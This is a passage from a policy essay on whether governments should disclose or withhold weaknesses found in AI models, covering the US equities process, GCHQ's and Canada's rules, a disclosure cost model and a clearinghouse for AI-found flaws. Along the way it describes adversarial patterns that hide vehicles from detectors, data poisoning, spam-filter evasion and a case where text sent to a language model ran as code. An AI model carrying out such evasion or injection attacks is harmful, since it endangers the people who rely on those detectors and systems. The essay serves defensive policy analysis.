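The Open Technology Institute, part of the think tank New America, had campaigned for reform of what it called a "highly secretive" process, and it welcomed the charter in *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017). Civil liberties groups objected to the exceptions, mainly because an agency can avoid review by promising a seller that it will keep a flaw secret. The FBI had already shown how this might happen. In 2016 it paid an outside party to unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California, then said that it had not bought the technical details of the method and so had nothing to submit.

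The charter makes this exception because agreements with foreign governments and private companies can limit what the United States may do with information they supply. An ally that shares a flaw on condition of secrecy will stop sharing if American officials pass it to the vendor. Much of what the United States could learn about deceived models would come on such terms, so it could not warn a detector's maker without the ally's consent, even if the board favored disclosure.

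The same reason is less persuasive for companies than for allies. A government agency can usually negotiate the terms when it buys a tool, and it could insist on the right to disclose the flaw after a year or two, though it would have to pay more or lose some sellers. An ally's intelligence service has less reason to accept such a condition, and the United States asks its own partners to promise the same secrecy.

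The agency still has to record each flaw it keeps out of the process, and since the 2019 law the intelligence committees should receive the totals by category. A committee could see from these totals that one category had doubled, but not whether the increase came from phones, routers or recognition models.

The exclusions for features and for systems without security have attracted less criticism, perhaps because they are harmless for most software, but they could matter more for models. When an attacker fools a detector, an official could almost always say that the product worked as designed on an input its designers hadn't expected. Adding two sentences to the charter would deal with this. One could define a weakness in a trained model as a vulnerability if an attacker can cause the failure deliberately. The other could state that public knowledge of a type of weakness does not make every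 instance publicly known. Neither sentence would commit the government to disclosing anything.

### The new clearinghouse for AI-found flaws

The executive order of June 2026 also created a channel alongside the equities process. It directed the Treasury, the NSA, CISA and other offices to form, with the AI industry, a clearinghouse that would coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, check the findings and distribute patches. The White House announced the clearinghouse's launch, under the name Gold Eagle, on 14 July, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

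According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, companies and agencies submit flaws that AI systems have discovered to Gold Eagle. Gold Eagle removes duplicates, confirms that the flaws are real and passes them to vendors through VINCE, a platform for coordinating disclosure at Carnegie Mellon University. The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department manage Gold Eagle.

Gold Eagle is a response to the growing number of flaws. Help Net Security reports that the number published each month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. An interagency board that meets monthly can discuss only a small number of them. The order does not explain what should happen if the clearinghouse finds a flaw that the NSA would like to keep secret, though officials may have settled this privately.

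Both the order and the published descriptions refer to software vulnerabilities, and they describe using AI to find flaws in code, not looking for flaws in AI. A bug in a model-serving library would fit this process easily. But a report that a detector can't see striped trucks might reach a reviewer who had no procedure for confirming it and no vendor patch to distribute. The reviewer would need the detector, test images and someone who could retrain the model, none of which a platform for exchanging software advisories provides.

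## Disclosing or withholding a weakness that a government has found

If the painted pattern that hides trucks from a commercial detector enters the vulnerabilities process, the agencies have to judge whether telling anyone about it would make people safer. With ordinary software, the case for disclosure usually depends on a patch, and the American charter is based on the assumption that there will be one. Lohn and Hoffman (2022) argue in *Securing AI*, a CSET policy brief, that this assumption often fails for learned models. They describe four ways model weaknesses differ from software flaws, and these don't all support the same decision on disclosure.

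### Fixes that only partly work

A weakness that comes from a model's training data can seldom be fixed completely. Lohn and Hoffman give the example of a competition to make image classifiers resist subtle noise patterns. The winners trained their classifier on more than a billion additional images, and its accuracy fell from 79 to 62 per cent. Altered images still fooled it more than half the time.

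Retraining can also cost more than a vendor will pay. OpenAI noticed a bug affecting its language model GPT-3 and decided not to spend an estimated $4.6 million on retraining. If a vendor can't or won't fix a weakness that the government reports to it, publishing the weakness may help attackers more than users. Lohn and Hoffman therefore recommend that disclosures concentrate on mitigations, such as adding a second sensor of a different kind or checking images before they reach the model.

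Later research supports the claim that fixes are partial. For generative AI, Alhajjar and colleagues recommend safeguards in the surrounding system, checks on where data came from and continuous monitoring instead of conventional updates. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences for language models. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the defences' developers had reported almost no successful attacks. Neither study tested a target detector, but both suggest that a new defence deserves little trust until someone has tried hard to beat it.

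The argument about cost has held up less well, at least for small models. An army that already retrains a drone's detector every month can add pictures of painted trucks to the next batch of training data, though the enemy can paint the trucks differently a week later.

### Weaknesses that come with the method

Lohn and Hoffman call many machine-learning systems inherently vulnerable, meaning that the vendor knows about a weakness and leaves it in place. The reason may be cost, lost accuracy, or a finding that defending against one attack makes another easier. For example, a defence that stops an enemy from hiding a tank from a classifier may make it easier to trick the classifier into detecting tanks that aren't there, so an army might sensibly refuse the patch.

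They compare such models with old software that its maker no longer supports. In 2017 the WannaCry attack hit Britain's National Health Service hard because it still used Windows XP machines that had no patch available. In both cases users bear the risk, often without knowing it.

A vendor may learn nothing from being told of a weakness. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) asked whether people should presume AI systems vulnerable until someone proves them secure, which would make private disclosure unnecessary. The chip company NVIDIA makes a similar argument about the CVE list of software flaws, saying that any model with unrestricted access is open to extraction, poisoning and hostile queries, so an entry for one model "adds no actionable value".

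NVIDIA's argument is strong for the general susceptibility of models but weak for a particular failure. Users can't do much with the knowledge that image classifiers are fallible, but if they hear that one detector misses trucks with a certain pattern at dusk, they can put a person on the evening shift. There is a precedent for listing such a failure. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) identifies two entries for machine-learning systems in the CVE list. One was for Proofpoint's email filter, after researchers built a copy of its learned scoring model and used it to write emails that the filter would score favourably. The other was for LangChain, a programming toolkit, where text sent to a language model could end up running as code.

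Two entries are very few. *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, published by the security company Palo Alto Networks in January 2026, still described poisoning and evasion as outside the scope of the CVE list and similar schemes.

### Models that differ from user to user

Many systems adapt to their owners. A phone that learns its owner's face may be open to a deceptive image that has no effect on anyone else's phone. Lohn and Hoffman point out that the usual way to find out who is affected, looking up the software version, then no longer works. The vendor also can't write one patch for everyone or easily check that a patch worked.

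This difference matters less where many people use the same model or assistant. The malicious add-on for an AI assistant that MITRE recorded in 2026 reached 16 users in eight hours without being adapted to each one. The 2020 exercise, in which MITRE's red team built its pattern on a stand-in model, shows that an attack built on one model can work on another. Drones fit the original description better, because a unit that retrains its detector on footage from its own sector may soon have one that no other unit uses.

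If a pattern works against only one version of a model, publishing it helps fewer attackers, but it also helps fewer defenders, and each defender must test its own model to see whether the warning applies. Lohn and Hoffman therefore want disclosures to include a working example of the attack, known as a proof-of-concept exploit. With ordinary software, a defender can usually check for a flaw without attacking anything.

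### Exploits that often fail

Publishing reliable exploits would be reckless, but Lohn and Hoffman think that attacks on models are usually unreliable. Their example is a pattern painted on a mobile missile launcher to hide it. One frame from a badly shaded angle may reveal the launcher. If the pattern works in 95 per cent of frames, and each frame is an independent test, the launcher has a less than 5 per cent chance of staying hidden for two seconds of video at 30 frames a second.

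Each real frame looks much like the one before, so the frames are not independent and the launcher's true chance of going undetected is higher than calculated. Many systems also raise an alarm only after several detections, which helps the launcher. The calculation still shows why a laboratory success rate measured on single photographs does little to predict whether an attack will work against a drone.

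*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), a workshop report, found that only one of MITRE's case studies as of September 2022, the poisoning of the chatbot Tay, resembled a real attack of a type researchers study. By July 2026 MITRE had classed 18 of the first 64 case studies as incidents, but it uses a looser test, so the two counts aren't directly comparable. *Mind the Gap* (2024) also lists weaknesses that people have exploited in working systems, including malware detectors and search engines.

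Attacks on software-based AI therefore now happen outside the laboratory. Computed patterns on vehicles may still be as unreliable as Lohn and Hoffman thought, and the RAND study from the same year also found many such attacks infeasible. But armies have used tyres, stripes and dummy aircraft, which are cheap and need no computation. A description of a crude trick that works is enough for someone else to use it.

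### Telling the users

Lohn and Hoffman conclude that disclosures should inform users and their security staff as well as vendors. They say some vulnerabilities now stay secret because no patch is possible, few people would install one, or the software already has other known flaws that nobody has fixed. Each reason depends on the assumption that disclosure is meant to produce a patch. If users can reduce the danger another way, none of these reasons justifies secrecy without further argument.

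The proposal moves a lot of work onto users, who have to decide, for example, whether to switch off a phone's face recognition or accept a less accurate detector that is harder to fool. Lohn and Hoffman expect organisations to need larger security teams, which a carmaker can afford more easily than a volunteer drone workshop.

Some users may not want a government to tell them about a weakness. Several participants in the workshop behind *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* thought that AI vulnerabilities attract more attention than many ordinary software flaws, which gives companies a reason not to disclose them or even to look for them. A government warning could reach companies that had avoided looking. But vendors would have good reason to resist, because the first company named would suffer for a weakness that its rivals might share and had never tested for.

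A public notice also reaches the enemy, which matters more for a military weakness than for most commercial ones.

### The British equities process

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, decides whether to keep a flaw secret through its own equities process, which it described publicly in November 2018. Specialists from across the intelligence agencies sit on a technical panel. Above the panel are an equity board, which brings in other departments as required, and an oversight committee chaired by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ. According to *The Equities Process*, a page from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, the test is whether there is a "clear and overriding national security benefit" in keeping the flaw secret. The *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* adds that GCHQ always starts from the position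 that disclosure is in the national interest.

Lohn and Hoffman quote an exception that matters for models. GCHQ said in 2018 that Britain does not disclose flaws in software that is unsupported or "vulnerable-by-design", because there is "no security benefit in fixing a single vulnerability in inherently vulnerable software". IPCO's current description includes only the general test, so it doesn't show whether the exception still applies in those words.

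The reasoning is sound for a factory controller that obeys any command from anyone, because repairing one hole leaves the attacker with all the others. An official could extend the reasoning to learned detectors, since an enemy whose pattern stops working can look for another. Weaknesses in most military recognition models would then be exempt from disclosure.

But users of a model can protect themselves without a fix, unlike users of the controller. If a detector fails mainly at dusk, for example, they can take extra precautions then. GCHQ's argument concerns the benefit of fixing a flaw, while Lohn and Hoffman's concerns the benefit of knowing about one. Officials could accept both arguments and still tell users about the weakness.

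According to Tech Monitor, GCHQ's published criteria for deciding whether to disclose a flaw include how likely someone else is to discover it, how likely someone is to exploit it, and whether users could mitigate it without a patch, for example by changing a setting. Ian Levy, then technical director of the NCSC, said officials might also keep a flaw secret because disclosing it could make the product's users less secure.

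Canada's rules would probably exclude the painted truck at an earlier stage. The framework published by the CSE, Canada's signals intelligence agency, defines a vulnerability as a weakness that lets an unauthorised user access a system, which paint does not do. For flaws that do qualify, officials consider whether another capability would achieve the same result. This criterion suits models well because, if many patterns defeat a detector, an agency could disclose one and keep using another.

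Britain also has an outside check on these decisions from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, whose oversight became a legal requirement on 8 December 2022. The *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists this oversight among the duties that the commissioner's office has taken on without extra money. The people who make the decisions still come mostly from the intelligence agencies. In ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*, Levy responded to this kind of complaint by saying that if the NCSC were separate from GCHQ, the agencies would still find flaws but the NCSC would see fewer of them.

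### A simple model of the choice

The disagreement between GCHQ's exception and Lohn and Hoffman's position depends on a few quantities, which a simple model can separate. Let H be the harm if an adversary uses the weakness, and r the chance that the adversary finds it without help. If the government does not disclose the weakness, the expected harm is rH.

If the government discloses, users take precautions that remove a share m of the harm, leaving (1 − m)H. An adversary that would have found the weakness anyway still has it. One that would not have found it now obtains it with probability a. The adversary therefore has the weakness with probability r + (1 − r)a, and the expected harm is (1 − m)H[r + (1 − r)a]. Subtracting this from rH gives the harm that disclosure prevents:

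**H[rm − (1 − m)(1 − r)a]**

The term rm is the gain from protecting people against an adversary that would have found the weakness on its own. The other term is the loss from arming an adversary that would not have found it. Disclosure is worthwhile if the gain minus the loss is larger than the operational value the government gives up, measured on the same scale.

The values below are illustrative, with H set at 100. Nobody has measured m or a for a military model.

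| Case | r | m | a | Harm prevented by disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software-like flaw | 0.06 | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.7 |
| Model-like weakness | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| Model-like weakness, harder to copy | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | +8 |
| Model-like weakness, no mitigation possible | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −25 |
| Model-like weakness, told in confidence to some users | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.05 | +5.4 |

In the software-like case, disclosure has a very small net benefit, because it greatly raises an adversary's chance of finding the flaw from only 6 per cent. Almost any intelligence use of the flaw would outweigh that benefit, which disappears if users remove less than about 89 per cent of the harm.

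The result for the model-like weakness depends heavily on whether outsiders can copy the attack. Cutting a from 0.5 to 0.2 moves the result by 10.5 points and turns a loss into a gain. With m at 0.3, disclosure prevents harm as long as a is below about 0.43. Lohn and Hoffman's claim about brittle exploits matters most here. If they are right about computed patterns, a government should usually publish them. If the weakness is that a detector ignores trucks under tarpaulins, a is close to 1 and the government should consider disclosure more carefully.

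GCHQ's exception corresponds to the row with no mitigation, where m is zero. The formula can't give a positive result there, so withholding the weakness is always at least as good as disclosing it. Lohn and Hoffman's position requires only that precautions remove a large enough share of the harm to make disclosure worthwhile. That share is one third when r and a are both 0.5.

The last row describes a warning to allied forces and a few trusted companies. It covers only half as much of the harm as a public notice would, but it gives away very little. With these numbers, it does better than publication at the higher value of a. It would miss overlooked users such as border police and carmakers.

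Disclosing a weakness may also lose the government less operational value for a model than for software. A software patch closes the flaw for friendly users and for any adversary who runs the same program. But if the best available precaution for a model removes only 30 per cent of the harm, an adversary who adopts it remains exposed, and the government keeps much of its advantage. This does not hold if the adversary stops using the model.

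### How often others find the same flaw

Estimates of r for software differ. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 exploits written for flaws that vendors did not yet know about. They estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in such a stockpile within a year. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied records of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in browsers, Android phones and other software. They found that 15 to 20 per cent were discovered independently at least twice within a year.

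RAND studied flaws that skilled people had chosen to keep, which may be harder to find than average, and could count only discoveries that became public. By contrast, Herr and his co-authors studied products that thousands of people search for flaws to earn bounties. An adversary's intelligence service does not publish the flaws it finds, so the true figure could be higher than either estimate.

The choice between the two rates matters because raising r from 0.06 to between 0.15 and 0.2 raises the harm prevented by disclosing the software-like flaw from 0.7 to between 9 and 14. Both rates are yearly, so the chance that others will disclose a flaw grows the longer a government keeps it secret. At RAND's rate, that chance is about 25 per cent after five years.

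Both estimates also predate AI systems that search code well. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* argues that security work is now limited by checking and repairing flaws rather than by finding them. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave companies access to its Mythos model to search for flaws. As of the project's 22 May 2026 update, software maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious bugs formally reported to them through the project, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on vulnerability disclosure by the group disclose.io. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) includes a summary of an article that describes such tools emerging in both China and the United States.

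Easier discovery raises r, which favours disclosure. Slower patching lowers m, which favours withholding, as does a higher a. SecurityWeek's opinion article *Is Patching Dead?* claims that a machine can turn a description of a flaw into a working exploit in twenty hours. With r at 0.2 and a at 0.5, a fall in m from 0.9 to 0.5 changes the result of disclosure from a gain of 14 to a loss of 10. Software could come to resemble models, with vendors unable to repair flaws as fast as others learn of them.

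No rediscovery rate for weaknesses in models appears to have been published. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* asked in 2018 which findings could serve the purpose that discovery and exploitation rates serve in debates on software, and the question is still open. The value of 0.5 in the table is a guess. It is well above the software figure because an adversary doesn't need to find the same pattern as the government, only one that defeats the detector.

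Several teams could measure how often attackers independently find the same weakness by separately attacking the same detector and listing the conditions under which each made it fail. If two teams found 20 failures each and 8 were the same, the overlap would be 40 per cent. A defence ministry could run this exercise on its own models and publish the overlap rate while keeping the failure conditions secret.

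### Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle, the American clearinghouse that Executive Order 14409 created, may change these quantities, mainly for code. Accounts differ slightly on who runs it. The law firm Wiley Rein's alert *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) lists the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department as joint managers, while CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* says the Treasury is in charge and the others contribute.

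Participation is voluntary. AI companies, or others using their models, are meant to search software for flaws, software companies to write the patches, and operators of critical infrastructure to install them. A White House official told reporters that the search would involve commercial models, including Mythos. CISA still wants people to report flaws found by traditional means directly through the VINCE platform, and active attacks through the separate incident channels.

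Mayer Brown notes that the announcement doesn't explain how long findings stay among participants or whether a software company may warn customers outside the programme. Companies may hesitate over legal risk, because the 2015 law that protects them from liability when they share cyber threat information was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it.

The clearinghouse's relation to the vulnerabilities equities process is not publicly defined. Neither Wiley Rein nor Mayer Brown mentions the process. The clearinghouse exists to get flaws fixed, while the equities process decides whether they should be. Their leadership also differs. The US government's charter calls for someone outside any single agency to lead the equities process, so National Security Council staff coordinate it.

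The overlap will come from flaws that government staff find. Under the same order, developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to powerful models before release. If NSA analysts use such a model to find an unknown flaw in a router, the charter's wording implies that the flaw should go to the equities process as a new government discovery. If a company uses the same model to find the same flaw and sends it to Gold Eagle, the flaw is on its way to the vendor. NSA staff could learn of the company's finding before the vendor does, and no published rule covers what they may do with it in the meantime.

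Gold Eagle takes in flaws found by AI. These are easy to confuse with flaws in AI, and one discovery can be both. For example, someone could use an AI system to compute a thousand paint schemes that defeat a vehicle detector. Nothing published about Gold Eagle invites or rules out such a submission.

### Proposals for a separate process

Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for a separate equities process for models. Existing proposals cover what to do once someone has decided to disclose a weakness, and contain little on whether a government may keep one for its own use.

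Spring and Householder (2021), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, considered what would happen if machine learning flaws were given CVE numbers. They hoped it would help researchers, who know about weaknesses in algorithms, communicate with the people who run systems that depend on those algorithms. In the same year Dempsey and Grotto, in *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, wanted federal cybersecurity policy to address AI weaknesses expressly. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* goes furthest, proposing a separate procedure for model flaws, parallel to the one for software, in which a researcher tells the vendor and gives it time to act before publishing.

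A related bill before Congress, the American Leadership in AI Act, would have the standards agency NIST add AI systems to the national vulnerability database and create a federal process for reporting AI vulnerabilities, according to an earlier issue of *Policy Pulse*. Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced the bill. A database entry would make it easier for an official to check whether a vendor already knows about a weakness, but it would not oblige any agency to report one that it had found.

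A separate equities process for AI models could include people able to test whether a weakness persists in the current version. They could review a withheld weakness at each new version rather than once a year, and treat a warning to users as a normal outcome instead of a substitute for a patch.

The strongest objection to a separate board for weaknesses in learned models is that officials would have to sort flaws into two kinds, and many belong to both. In the LangChain case, the attack entered as text given to a model and did its damage through ordinary code. If one process were more lenient than the other, an agency that wanted to keep a flaw secret would have a reason to describe it as the kind the lenient process handles. There may also be too few cases to justify another board, since no public record shows that a weakness in a learned model has ever reached the existing one. And in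 every meeting, someone would repeat NVIDIA's argument that the weakness under discussion is a property of all models and so not a secret.

A specialist panel inside the present process would avoid the sorting problem, because the same board would decide both kinds of case. Britain already works roughly this way, with technical experts assessing a flaw before the equity board considers it. But the panel would depend on commands to submit what they find, and a unit that considers a paint scheme camouflage has no reason to send it to a vulnerabilities board.
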